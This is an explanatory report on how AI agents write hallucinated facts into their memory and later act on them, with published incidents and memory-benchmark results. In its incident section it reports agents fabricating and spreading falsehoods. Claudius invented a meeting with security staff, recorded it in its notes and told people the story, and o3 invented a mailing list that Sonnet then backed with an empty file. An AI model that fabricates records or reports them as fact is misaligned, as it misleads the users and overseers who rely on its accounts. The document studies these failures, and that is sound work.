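# Hallucinated facts in AI agents' memory: how they come to be treated as true, and what source labels do about it

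## How agents store notes and how a false one gets in

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a customer database and using the results to choose its next step. Agent memory is text that the agent saves outside the model and reads back in later steps or sessions, such as a file of notes, a summary or a set of database entries. Language models also hallucinate, which means they state as fact things that have no support in their evidence or in the world. If an agent saves a hallucination, it may read it back days later as one of its own records and base further work on it. A stored record that asserts something untrue, or something that nobody said, is a false memory. False memories can arise in ordinary use, without an attacker and with the storage software working as intended.

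### Why agents keep notes, and in what form

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Its weights do not change in use, and each call works only from the text in the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can process at once. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a debugging assistant that works on one large codebase. Without memory, it has to relearn the directory layout every Monday, and it retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The same limit applies within a single long session. When a developer turns on Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a notes-file feature for the company's Claude models, the software adds an instruction to the prompt warning the model that its "context window might be reset at any moment" and that it may lose any progress it has not recorded.

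A notes file, or scratchpad, is the simplest kind of memory. In Anthropic's version, the model requests operations on a directory of files (view, create, replace, insert, delete, rename) and the developer's application executes them. The model has a standing instruction to look in this directory before doing anything else and to record "status / progress / thoughts" as it works. Because the instruction includes thoughts, the model can record conjectures in the file as well as finished results.

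Running summaries, by contrast, replace the original text. As a conversation nears the limit of the context window, a model condenses it and keeps only the summary. Anthropic calls this compaction and combines it with clearing old tool results. It says memory files are kept outside the window and survive. Du warns of "summarization drift", in which every round of compression drops details that occur rarely. In his hypothetical example, an agent has 50 interactions a day, and after a week its 350 turns have gone through at least three rounds of compression. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive the first round but be gone by the third. Du adds that users of long-running chatbots and coding assistants have reported similar failures.

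Many products instead keep a searchable database of facts. A model reads the conversation and extracts short statements, such as a customer's preference for email. The usual index converts each statement into a list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings are close together, and a search returns the ones nearest to the query. This works for finding similar text but, as Du notes, not for finding what caused what. Other stores use SQL tables or graphs of linked entities, which preserve those relations, but someone must design their layout in advance. Production systems mostly combine these types.

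The last form is the saved log of a past run, with every action and observation in order, often accompanied by lessons that a model has drawn from it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents free to choose kept the raw episodes by default, and did better than agents forced to condense them. The lessons are less reliable than the log. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 355 failures on tasks that their agent had solved in all three runs without memory, and had a language model judge what went wrong. The judge traced 52% of the failures to a memory item that the agent had followed. In 70 cases, a fifth of the total, the item itself was wrong. The other 171 failures showed no link to memory. The judge may have erred in either direction, so the split is approximate. Lee and colleagues explain that a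 run ends with a single label, success or failure, which does not show which of its many actions mattered, so the lesson is a guess. Most systems then give the agent the lesson without the log, which leaves it no way to check the lesson against what happened.

### The cycle, and what passes through it

All these forms share a cycle. Du names its parts write, manage and read. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, set it out as three operations on a store *M*. A formation operation takes what the agent has produced at the current step and selects material worth keeping. An evolution operation fits that material into the store by merging duplicates, settling conflicts and discarding what seems useless. Retrieval then selects from the store a piece of text *m* that suits the present observation *o* and the task *Q*, and the model chooses its action from those three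 inputs:

*a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*)

where π stands for the model and its prompt. Consolidation, the step in which a model rewrites conversation or logs into short records, can fall under formation or evolution, depending on the product.

According to Hu and colleagues, formation may draw on tool outputs, reasoning traces, partial plans, the agent's evaluations of its own work, and feedback from the environment. The same operation therefore stores both a database reading and an assumption made partway through a chain of reasoning. Hu and colleagues leave the internal structure of *M* open, so a designer can give every record a source field, but nothing in the cycle requires one.

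### A guessed renewal date

In an invented example, a small software supplier uses an agent to manage its client accounts. In October, a manager asks it for a summary of a client, Harlow Dental. The agent queries the customer database, which returns a contract start date of 9 November of the previous year and an empty renewal date field. The model reasons that such contracts usually run for twelve months, so it gives 9 November as the renewal date in the summary. Harlow actually signed for two years. At this point, the context window still contains all the evidence that the date is a guess, including the empty field.

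The agent then writes the note "Harlow Dental: renewal probably 9 Nov, assuming 12-month term." The note marks the date as an assumption but leaves out the empty field, so a later reader cannot see that the agent looked for the date and failed to find it. Clearing old tool results can make this worse. Anthropic's method drops the results but keeps the record of each call, which leaves a query to the customer database followed by a date. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that every memory write should carry its source type, time, author, supporting evidence, confidence and the operation that produced it. Without these, a later check can examine only the record's wording. None of the memory systems the paper reviewed fully supported checking a memory against its evidence.

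That night a scheduled job consolidates the week's notes into client records, and the note becomes "Harlow Dental. Renewal date: 9 November." The job has dropped the word "probably", as models often do with hedges when they rewrite text, and it has also dropped the assumption about the term. The record now has the same format as the one next to it, "Harlow Dental. Billing contact: M. Osei", which did come from the database. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) adds that an agent cannot derive a conclusion again once compression has removed its source.

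A week later the manager asks for a plan of the coming month's client work. The agent searches its memory for renewals and deadlines, and both Harlow records come back as lines of text. Retrieval selects for relevance, so the false record ranks high because it contains a renewal date. The agent books a renewal call for 26 October, drafts a price proposal and moves another client's review to make room. It also saves a note that the call is booked ahead of the 9 November renewal, so the store now holds two entries with the wrong date.

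A better model could not have caught the error on that second Monday from the record alone. If the database field had really read 9 November, the store would hold exactly the same sentence after consolidation. Given the same observation *o* and the same task *Q*, the model would receive identical input in both cases, and no amount of reasoning could tell them apart. The agent could query the customer database again and would immediately find the field empty, but it has little reason to do so when the record looks settled.

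Even with the original exchange in view, a model can mistake its own words for the user's. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested this with word pairs in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. In half the trials the model received both words and repeated the second; in the other half it received only the first and made up the second. It was later asked where the second word had come from. When the question came within the same trial, all six models identified their own words every time, since the word was still right there in the text. When it came only after a whole block of pairs, and the models received no feedback on their answers, they correctly attributed 76% of the supplied words and 38% of their own. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50%, so the models tended to credit the user with words they had produced themselves. Their stated confidence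 in the delayed test did not predict whether an answer was correct.

Word pairs are very different from client records, and the six models were open ones from the Gemma and Llama families, well behind the current frontier. The average score on self-generated words also hides a wide range, from 3% to almost 90% across models and conditions. Still, the models tended to mistake their own inventions for outside facts, which is the error that matters for a notes file. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) offers a structural reason: a language model processes all its input as one flat sequence of tokens, and when that input mixes several sources, the model cannot reliably tell which passage came from which source.

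Some products do record where a memory came from. With Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can see which agent and session produced it. For the Harlow record, that log would identify the session from the right Monday. But a guess and a database reading from the same session would carry the same label, so someone would have to open the session to find out whether the date was guessed or read from the database.

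### Memorisation hallucinations and the four origins

The failure on the second Monday is what Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) call a memorisation hallucination. Their survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, sorts agent errors by the stage at which they arise. In a memorisation hallucination, an agent implicitly assumes that its memory is accurate and does not validate it, so it may act on memories that are outdated, fabricated or conflated. The survey describes two types and gives a calendar example of each. In a retrieval hallucination, the agent brings up irrelevant or non-existent information. For example, the calendar has a project meeting at ten today and a customer meeting at one tomorrow, but the agent reports both as tomorrow's. In an update hallucination, the agent changes or deletes memory wrongly. For example, a user asks it to cancel tomorrow morning's meetings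 and it clears the afternoon as well.

The Harlow date fits the definition better than it fits either half of the division, because retrieval returned the right record for the query and there was never a correct entry for an update to damage. The nearest cause that Lin and colleagues list is inaccurate writing, meaning summaries that omit or distort details. That covers the lost "probably" but not the guess itself. They found few methods for detecting memory errors, which they attributed to the number of intermediate steps between a memory and the final output, and no work in which agents verified their own memories. As of 2025, most studies looked at a single pass through the agent's loop, whereas the Harlow error took two sessions and a nightly job to form.

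Sorting false memories by origin makes it clearer which check would catch them. The wrong renewal date could have come from outside, for example from a typo in a client's email. The note would then match its source, and only a second source could expose the error. Deliberate poisoning of an agent's memory also comes from outside. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compares such cases with the sleeper effect in human memory, in which a claim from a low-credibility source still influences people after they have forgotten the source.

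The date could also have been correct when the note was written. If Harlow had extended its contract in September, a note from August would be stale, and checking its timestamp and looking up the date again would resolve the error. Du's example of a stale memory is an assistant that sends a birthday card to a user's former partner at an old address.

An extraction error occurs when a model misrecords a fact that the source states correctly. For example, a contract might give 9 October as the deadline for notice and 9 November as the renewal date, and the model might record 9 October as the renewal date. The record can then be checked against the contract, and benchmark studies that count false memories can rely on such comparisons.

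That comparison doesn't catch a fact the agent invented, which is the subject here. Someone who checks the Harlow record against the transcript of the first Monday will find the same date in the agent's summary, but the summary had no source for it. Wang and colleagues describe the general risk as memory preserving a weak inference as if it were a stable fact. Du suggests ranking what a user stated above what an agent inferred, which is sensible but works only if the store recorded which was which at the time of writing. The other three origins matter below where they share this mechanism, as when a stale address or a stranger's falsehood also loses its date or source in the store.

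## Incidents in which agents relied on their own inventions

Harlow Dental is an invented client, but agents in real use have made similar mistakes, and the people running them have published accounts. Google and Anthropic each described failures of their own models, a developer posted rows from a private database, and the organisers of a public experiment kept a timeline of their agents' work. These accounts vary in how much they prove, because only the developer's reproduces the false records as the agent stored them. In the others, readers need some care to separate what an agent wrote into its memory from what it said in passing.

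### Gemini and the Tea

In 2025 Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue on a public stream. The first run ended on 2 May after 813 hours. A second began on 22 May and took 406.5 hours. Google's Gemini Team wrote frankly about both runs, including what went wrong, in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the model family.

Zhang's harness, the software around the model, kept several kinds of record. The model maintained a list of primary, secondary and tertiary goals, with further entries for matters such as exploration and contingency plans. Roughly every 100 actions it also wrote a summary, which replaced the original messages, as Zhang explains on his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). Every 1,000 turns the agent compressed the existing summaries again. The screens and dialogue behind a belief could therefore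 be gone within about 100 actions, while the belief itself passed from one summary to the next for the rest of the game. The model could not invent map tiles, because the harness filled in the map from the game's memory as the player explored.

In Pokémon Red and Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the player's way until he gets a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants an item called Tea, which the original games do not contain. Gemini mixed up the two versions and concluded several times that it needed the Tea. It spent what the Gemini Team calls "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard. The search had no natural end, because Gemini could not easily tell an item that didn't exist from one it hadn't found yet.

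The Gemini Team uses the term "context poisoning" for an especially bad form of such fixations, though no attacker is involved. Misinformation about the state of the game gets into many parts of the context, and the agent pursues impossible or irrelevant goals. Undoing this can often take a very long time.

That passage names the goals and the summary as places where misinformation collected, but it reproduces no stored entry from either. It quotes the belief that walking into a house and out again might make a guard move. It also describes a tactic that poisoning can lead to, in which the agent deliberately lets all its Pokémon faint so that the game returns the player to the nearest Pokémon Center, at the cost of half the player's money. The Tea comes up earlier, as one of several fixations that *Gemini 2.5* attributes to goal-setting and to a second instance of the model. The agent therefore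 probably stored a goal involving the Tea, but the paper never states that it did. The explicit link comes from a commentator's blog post, *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, which gives the Tea only as an example of a hallucination that could fix the agent on an impossible goal if it got into the goals list.

The second instance, Guidance Gemini, was supposed to catch such errors. Every 25 turns it read the same context as the player, criticised the play and tried to point out hallucinations. It also wrote a "walkthrough" of what to do next. Zhang warns that this came from Gemini's training data and could often be wrong or incomplete. A reviewer that has learned to confuse the same two games is unlikely to notice that the Tea belongs to the other one, especially if the goals and summary it reads already mention the Tea.

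For the second run, the prompt told the model to play as a complete newcomer and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. The Gemini Team says this seems to have worked at least partly, since the agent avoided several hallucinations from other games, though it may also have kept the agent from using correct knowledge in a few critical places. The halved playing time doesn't measure the prompt's effect, because the second run also used a newer version of the model and a finished harness. The prompt made one kind of false belief less likely, but any that did arise could still enter the summaries. In June 2025, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* still listed tentative plans, each with a question mark, to improve memory management and to give Gemini a way to write notes.

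In 2026 Karten and colleagues, at Princeton and Google DeepMind, published Continual Harness, a follow-up that changed the memory more thoroughly. A component called the refiner edits the agent's prompt, skills, helper agents and memory at regular intervals during a single continuous game. According to the summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), an agent that started from scratch with this method closed most of the gap to a harness that experts had built by hand, but the small Flash-Lite model stalled early. *Prime Agent* (2026), which builds the same idea into another system, describes memories as separate entries that the agent can correct or delete. The software records each edit's trigger and purpose, and keeps old versions so that edits can be reversed.

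That is an improvement on prose summaries of summaries, where a false sentence isn't stored separately and has no history. Someone who discovers a false Tea entry could see when it appeared and remove it. But the refiner works from the record of the agent's play, and if it draws the wrong conclusion from that record, the version history will record the mistake too. Rollback makes the repair faster, but someone has to find the bad entry first.

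### The shop agent's meeting with security

Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. They called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. According to Anthropic's published account, Claudius also had a tool for keeping notes, such as cash balances.

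On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, in person to sign its contract. The next morning it promised customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

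Claudius then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its internal notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place. Claudius said it had learned there that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a real person. It gave the employees this explanation, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic confirms that Claudius wrote an invented event into its notes and then told people the same story. Its account does not establish that Claudius reread the note first, since the invention may still have been in its context window. Anthropic also does not say that the notes mentioned Sarah or Evergreen Terrace. The case is firm evidence that agents write false records, but weaker evidence that they retrieve them.

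The note would also have been a hard test for source labels, because it named a source. A memory system that labeled claims by the note's wording would have attributed the model's invention to the company's security staff. Ranjan and colleagues found that models made the same kind of misattribution with word pairs. To catch the error, the system would have needed a record that Claudius did not write, such as the log of its actual messages, which would have shown no meeting.

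In this case people found the errors quickly because Claudius was making claims about them and their colleagues. The errors caused about a day of confusion and took up some staff time. The shop lost money, but Anthropic attributes the steepest drop to metal cubes that Claudius bought and priced below cost. Claudius also hallucinated a Venmo account and for a time told customers to send payments to it, which might have hurt them more directly. It is unknown whether the notes contained the account details.

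Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. The setup did involve some deception, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was actually using Slack. April Fool's Day seems to have given Claudius a way out of its confusion, and the invented meeting may have helped. But the notes then contained a false explanation for the whole episode, so an engineer who relied on them to diagnose the fault would have looked for a prank.

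### A denial stored as fact

*Sonnet hallucinated. My agent stored it as fact* (חן, 2026) gives the clearest view of a false memory, but it is also the least corroborated source, since it is one person's report about a home-built assistant. חן prints the rows from the assistant's database and offers a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole file on request. The fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered the file since its creation, but not whether the story is accurate.

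On 17 April 2026 the developer asked the assistant about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had been in the news for ten days and was available only to members of a security programme. The assistant was supposed to use a model on the developer's own machine, but that model was timing out, so the question went to Anthropic's Sonnet in the cloud. Its answer was that Mythos was folklore about Claude and not an actual model. A separate summarising step then extracted statements from the conversation and saved them. One record was "Claude Mythos is not a real AI model or cybersecurity system". A second called the name folklore or rumour, and a third stated that there was no such system to gain access to. The one wrong answer had become three records that appeared to support one another. A fourth described the developer as asking about something "they believed might be" an AI model, which recast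 correct knowledge as a mistaken belief.

All four rows had "fact" in the category column and "summary" in the source column. The source label was accurate, but it identified only the process that wrote the row, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the claim came from a model's unsupported answer. The developer had planned a two-stage check in which the local model would filter claims first. With that model down, the software stored the claims as facts instead of holding them back or marking them as unchecked.

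Four days later, the developer asked the assistant the same question in a fresh session and got the same denial. When the developer asked it to justify the denial, the word "memory" in the request caused the software to send the question to the database search, which listed the stored rows. These contained the original error, now labelled as fact.

חן concludes that the stored rows caused the repeated denial. They may well have, but the report does not rule out a simpler explanation, that Sonnet answered again and denied that Mythos existed for the same reason as the first time, without drawing on memory. A run with the rows removed would have separated the two causes. The database could not show whether Sonnet had answered, because it had no column for the model that produced each answer, a gap that the developer lists among the faults. The response to the challenge is better evidence that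 memory played a part, since those rows could only have come from the store.

The developer had taken the assistant offline on 17 April, suspecting a break-in, and inspected the database four days later. The developer found no intruder, only the assistant's own summaries. These had therefore caused a security scare and an investigation as well as the wrong answers. It is unclear how the timing of the second question fits with the shutdown.

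One reader of the post could find no primary source for Mythos and asked whether Sonnet had been right. If so, the memory would have held a true claim and the owner would have introduced an error. The developer replied with links to Anthropic's announcements of 7 April. The database alone could not have settled the question because it contained only one side of the dispute. Another reader objected to the popular suggestion of storing only claims that the model is confident about, because Sonnet's denial had sounded certain. The developer first tried to fix the problem by making the assistant search the web before answering questions about unfamiliar terms. The developer said this lowered the error rate but did not eliminate errors.

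### A mailing list for a real party

In AI Village, an experiment by the research group AI Digest, several agents pursue a shared goal in public. They have memory files, their own virtual computers and a group chat, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. In May 2025 the organisers asked four of them to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

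While the agents were preparing invitations, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 told Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts. They kept searching even after several people repeatedly told them that the file had never existed.

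The file was empty, so the invention was only in its name. To an agent that came across it, the file would look like a failed export, which suggests that a complete copy exists somewhere. Sonnet could have produced this evidence without believing in the list, just by finding the most literal way to carry out an instruction to fetch something. The agents eventually held their event in a San Francisco park. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reports that about 25 people attended and that the project took 33 days. The search for the list took up roughly an eighth of that time.

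### Slow to undo, and hard to count

These cases show that agents write down things they made up and act on them, even without an attacker. They also show that telling the agent it is wrong may not be enough. The Village agents were told of the error many times. In the developer's assistant, a correction in conversation would have left the rows in the database, where the next session could read them. In Zhang's harness, a false belief could be in both the goals and the summary, so deleting it from one would have left it in the other.

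The published cases do not show how long such errors usually last, because people rarely write about a false note that they spotted and deleted within five minutes. The cases also lean towards absurd errors, which are easier to notice. Viewers who knew the game could see that it had no Tea, and a vending agent's claim about wearing a blazer is hard to overlook. A renewal date that is wrong by a year is easier to miss, and errors of that sort may be more or less common than the published cases suggest.

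These cases don't show how often agents invent records, because nobody checked the records that caused no trouble. The row numbers in the developer's table had already passed 500, but the investigation traced one wrong claim through only a handful of rows. Anthropic reports one invented meeting without saying how many of Claudius's other notes were accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3 also date from 2025, and even a reliable rate for them might not apply to their successors. Measuring a rate requires the original conversations and every record made from them, which benchmark studies of memory systems use.

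## How often memory systems record things that were never said

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory products, which extract and store facts about users, on the same conversations. Every product whose records the researchers could inspect stored many statements that the conversations did not support. Most also left out more than half of what they should have recorded.

### Why a wrong answer does not locate the error

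Most earlier benchmarks test a memory system end to end. They feed it a long conversation, ask questions afterwards and count the correct answers. If *D* is the conversation and *q* a question, the answer comes out of a chain of operations:

*answer* = A(R(U(E(*D*)), *q*), *q*)

A memory system extracts facts, updates its records and retrieves them for a model that answers questions. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user called Barbara mentions her promotion to Senior Researcher, and the system later gives her title as Lead Research Scientist. It may have stored the wrong title, failed to replace an older one, or stored the right title and answered wrongly. The final score is the same in each case, although each needs a different fix. A correct answer is also weak evidence that the stored records are accurate, because a false record doesn't affect the score until a question depends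 on it.

Models sometimes answer wrongly even when their records are correct. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya sort memory failures into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. Three annotators labelled the results of 500 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark for chat assistants, and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The model confabulated even when the right answer was in the text it had loaded, whereas in the omissions it admitted that it had failed to find the information. Better retrieval could therefore reduce omissions but would not prevent these confabulations. The system tested answered only 24.9% of the questions correctly, so a stronger one might produce a different mix of errors.

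### Three tests on the same conversations

Chen and colleagues knew what each product should store because they had created the conversations, largely with language models. They invented 20 users, gave each one a profile, a career and changing tastes, and turned the events of their lives into chats with an assistant. The main dataset, HaluMem-Medium, has about 30,000 turns of dialogue, 3,467 questions and 14,948 annotated memory points, which are short statements about the user, such as a job title or a liking for parrots. Eight people checked 700 of the sessions, about half of the total, and judged 95.7% of the items correct, so the answer key contains some errors.

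The extraction test compares a product's records with the answer key after each session. Recall is the share of the expected facts that the product captured. Accuracy runs the other way and asks whether the dialogue or the answer key supports what the product stored. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gives each record a score *s* of 1 if everything in it has support, ½ if only part of it does, and 0 if nothing does:

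accuracy = (sum of *s* over all stored records) / (number of stored records)

Chen and colleagues also planted 2,648 distractors, which are false statements about the user that the assistant makes in passing and the user does not confirm. A good memory system should not store them.

The updating test covers 3,122 facts that change during the conversations. For each one, the judge decides whether the product updated it correctly, updated it incorrectly or missed the change. In the question-answering test, GPT-4o answers from the 20 most relevant records, and the judge marks each answer as correct, hallucinated or incomplete. This test includes trick questions, of which 828 ask about details that the user never mentioned and 769 contain a false premise.

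### Invention and omission in five products

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results on HaluMem-Medium, in per cent. "Invented" covers updates and answers with wrong or unsupported content, and "missed" covers those that were absent or incomplete. Mem0 appears twice because it also has a version that stores links between entities as a graph. Zep has no extraction scores because its interface could not list all the memories from a session.

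| Product | Expected facts captured | Extraction accuracy | Distractors stored | Updates: correct / invented / missed | Answers: correct / invented / missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43 | 61 | 43 | 25.5 / 0.5 / 74.0 | 53 / 19 / 28 |
| Mem0 (graph) | 43 | 62 | 44 | 24.5 / 0.3 / 75.2 | 55 / 19 / 26 |
| Memobase | 15 | 32 | 19 | 5.2 / 0.6 / 94.3 | 35 / 30 / 35 |
| MemOS | 74 | 60 | 55 | 62.1 / 0.4 / 37.5 | 67 / 15 / 18 |
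| Supermemory | 42 | 61 | 48 | 16.4 / 1.2 / 82.5 | 54 / 22 / 24 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3 / 0.4 / 52.3 | 55 / 22 / 23 |

Because partly supported records earned half marks, Mem0's average accuracy of 61% fits a range of error rates. At one extreme, 39% of its records could have had no support at all, with the rest fully supported. At the other, 78% could have contained some unsupported detail, with none completely invented. Memobase scored so low that at least about 35% of its records must have had no support.

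The unsupported material was mostly on subjects that the answer key did not cover. Chen and colleagues separately scored the records whose subject matched something in the key, whether or not the details were right. Mem0 had 10,556 of these and scored 86% on them. Its overall average was 61%, so its other 5,735 records must have scored about 14%. The same arithmetic gives about 14% for MemOS and 4% for Memobase. The products were therefore fairly reliable on the facts they were supposed to record but unreliable on the extra ones they added. Some of those extra records may have been true statements that drew on earlier sessions, which would lose marks if the judge saw only the current session.

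The distractors most resemble facts that agents invent, because they start with a false statement by the assistant. The Harlow renewal date got into the agent's memory in much the same way. The agent stated it, nobody objected, and the agent saved it in the next step. MemOS stored 55% of the distractors and Mem0 43%. Memobase stored only 19%, but it also captured only 15% of the facts it should have recorded. These figures cover cases where the assistant has already said something false about the user. The test does not measure how often that happens.

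Chen and colleagues then lengthened the conversations to about a million tokens per user by adding general-knowledge and mathematics questions, which contain almost nothing personal. Supermemory's record count rose from 22,551 to 77,134, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 30%. Mem0, by contrast, stored only 2,433 records and captured 3% of the expected facts. Because it stored so little, it also took in few distractors, and would seem to have improved if judged only on resistance to them.

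The products made about 1% or less of the required updates incorrectly, but Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that invention is a minor problem in updating, because so few updates were completed at all. Memobase made 5.2% of the required changes correctly and 0.55% wrongly, so almost one in ten of its completed updates was false. For MemOS, the figure was about one in 150. Most missed updates happened because the product had never stored the original fact. Where it had, a missed update could leave a stale record, which the table counts as an omission even though a later reader would see a false statement.

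In question answering, between 15% and 30% of the answers were hallucinated. These include mistakes that GPT-4o made when the records were accurate, so the figures don't measure how often the memories were false. The products did better on the trap questions than on questions that required combining several facts or following a change over time.

Several of the paper's authors work at MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS, which had the best results on recall, updating and answers. However, the paper also reports that MemOS stored the most distractors. The paper's first version appeared in November 2025, and the products may have improved since.

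### Tracing wrong answers back to the store

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, sampled 300 errors that existing memory systems had made on LoCoMo, an older collection of long conversations with questions, and used GPT-5.2 to identify where each error began. When the system answered a question that had no answer in the conversation, instead of saying so, they traced 97.7% of the errors to writing memories. Where the conversation did contain the answer, they traced 63.8% of the errors to retrieval.

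They used a different procedure for each group. For a question with an answer, the judge checks whether the retrieved records contain it. If they do, the judge decides whether the error came from the model's reasoning or from the retrieved set, for example because a weaker record ranked above the right one. If they don't, the judge searches the whole store. If the answer is there, the failure to retrieve it is a retrieval error. If the answer appears only in the original conversation, the failure is a writing error, because the system never stored the answer or stored it wrongly.

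When the system invents a reply to a question without an answer, the judge looks for the source of that reply. It first checks whether any entry in the whole store "could plausibly be the source". If one could, the error counts as a writing error. If none could, the judge moves on to the retrieved records and then to the model itself.

That order makes it hard for the judge to attribute any error to retrieval. A system can retrieve only what it has stored, so a reply that the judge could trace to a retrieved record will normally have a source in the store too. The test also accepts entries that are only loosely related. Ha and colleagues illustrate retrieval errors with a model that reads two true records, about regular exercise and a health check-up, and then states that the user's blood type is O+. A judge who followed the instructions might well attribute that error to writing, although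 both records were accurate. The 97.7% figure is therefore probably too high.

Human reviewers agreed with 93% of the detailed labels. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 applied the categories as people would, but reviewers using the same categories would not have exposed a problem with the order of the questions. The result for answerable questions is less vulnerable to this problem because the judge starts with what the model was given. However, "retrieval" in that result includes cases where the right record was retrieved but other records distracted the model from it.

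### Separate stores for facts, events and procedures

Ha and colleagues attribute many of the errors to systems that store different kinds of memory together. They found such mixing in 55.6% of the errors on answerable questions and 66.6% of those on unanswerable questions. In their example, a store contains three records about ibuprofen. One warns that it can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, another notes that a friend of the user took it for a headache and felt better, and the third is a rule to recommend common painkillers for headaches. A system that treats all three as the same kind of evidence may turn the friend's experience into a general fact, and may also retrieve that experience without the warning.

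The proposed remedy, MemGuard, splits each conversation into small statements and labels each one as a fact, an event or a procedure. A second pass looks for anything the first one missed. The statements then go into three separate stores, and a new record can revise only records of its own type. When a question arrives, a model estimates how useful each type will be and divides the retrieval slots accordingly. Links between related records let the search cross from one store to another. On the PerLTQA benchmark, separate storage alone reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 69.7%, but the full system, with the links and estimates, reached 79.4%.

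On HaluMem-Medium, MemGuard captured 90.5% of the expected facts with an accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 62% for the best product in the table. It made 70.8% of updates correctly, invented 0.35% and missed 28.9%. However, Ha and colleagues ran it on GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge, while the products' published scores used GPT-4o for both. They call the comparison conservative because GPT-4o is the stronger model for building memories, but the change of judge may also affect the scores. When they repeated the test with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, accuracy fell to 74.5%, which is about 13 points above the best product but less than half of the original gain.

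MemGuard's better records did not lead to the best answers. It answered 59.5% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16.3%, while MemOS answered 67% correctly and hallucinated on 15%. MemGuard also took about 18 seconds to write ten records, compared with 0.2 seconds for MemOS.

The labels show what kind of statement a record is but not who said it. Separate stores should make it harder to mistake one friend's headache for a medical fact. But the Harlow renewal date would still go into the store of facts, beside the billing contact, because a guessed date and a date from the database are the same type of statement.

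### One hallucination in 10,000 updates

Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) report far lower rates in *TRUSTMEM*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to consolidate a stream of text into memory one chunk at a time. For each chunk, the model produced several possible updates. A second language model scored them on whether they kept the important new information, preserved what was already stored and avoided unsupported additions. Training favoured the best update over the worst, and also rewarded the model when the finished memory helped to answer questions.

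Yang and colleagues tested the trained model on 463 examples it had not seen. GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, found a hallucination in 0.01% of the model's memory updates, a corrupted fact in 0.14% and an omission in 8.08%. One would expect omissions to be the most common error, because memory updates compress text.

Yang and colleagues report that TrustMem reduced hallucination by 50.0%, corruption by 79.1% and omission by 40.1% compared with the best competing system on each measure. That puts the competitors' rates at about 0.02%, 0.7% and 13.5%, respectively. So hallucination was already rare on this test without TrustMem's method, and the larger improvement was in corruption. The difference in hallucination may also come from very few cases. If each of the 463 examples had contributed 20 updates, a rate of 0.01% would mean about one error.

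Those competitors were other memory agents, most of which had also been trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the errors in the paper's examples are strange. One agent placed Voltaire in the wrong century. Another added a railway president to an entry on a genus of cactus. A third read a list of sample voice commands and recorded that the user had added an email address and checked the price of Shell shares.

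The comparison between TrustMem and untrained systems such as Mem0, which rely on a general-purpose model, comes from HaluMem. TrustMem captured 57% of the expected facts, compared with 43% for Mem0, 42% for Supermemory and 15% for Memobase. Its extraction accuracy was 68%, compared with 61% for both Mem0 and Supermemory and 32% for Memobase. TrustMem invented 0.53% of updates and missed 48.6%, which is similar to Zep. It hallucinated 6% of its answers and Mem0 hallucinated 19%, but these rates are difficult to compare because TrustMem's correct, hallucinated and incomplete answers account for only 74% of the total.

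The same trained consolidator hallucinated in one update in 10,000 on one test and lost almost a third of the marks for accuracy on another, partly because the tests used different material. The first used encyclopaedia passages, labelled examples and similar text from the collection that supplied the training data, whereas HaluMem consists of personal conversations with false statements planted in them. The scoring also differed. In the first test, GPT-4o-mini counted only major errors, meaning those likely to harm a later answer, while HaluMem deducts half a mark for any unsupported detail.

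TrustMem's judge also counted the existing memory as evidence. If a false statement was already in the store, the judge would not mark an update that repeated it as a hallucination. That is reasonable for testing a single update, but it means a low hallucination rate per update does not show that the whole store is accurate.

### What each percentage counts

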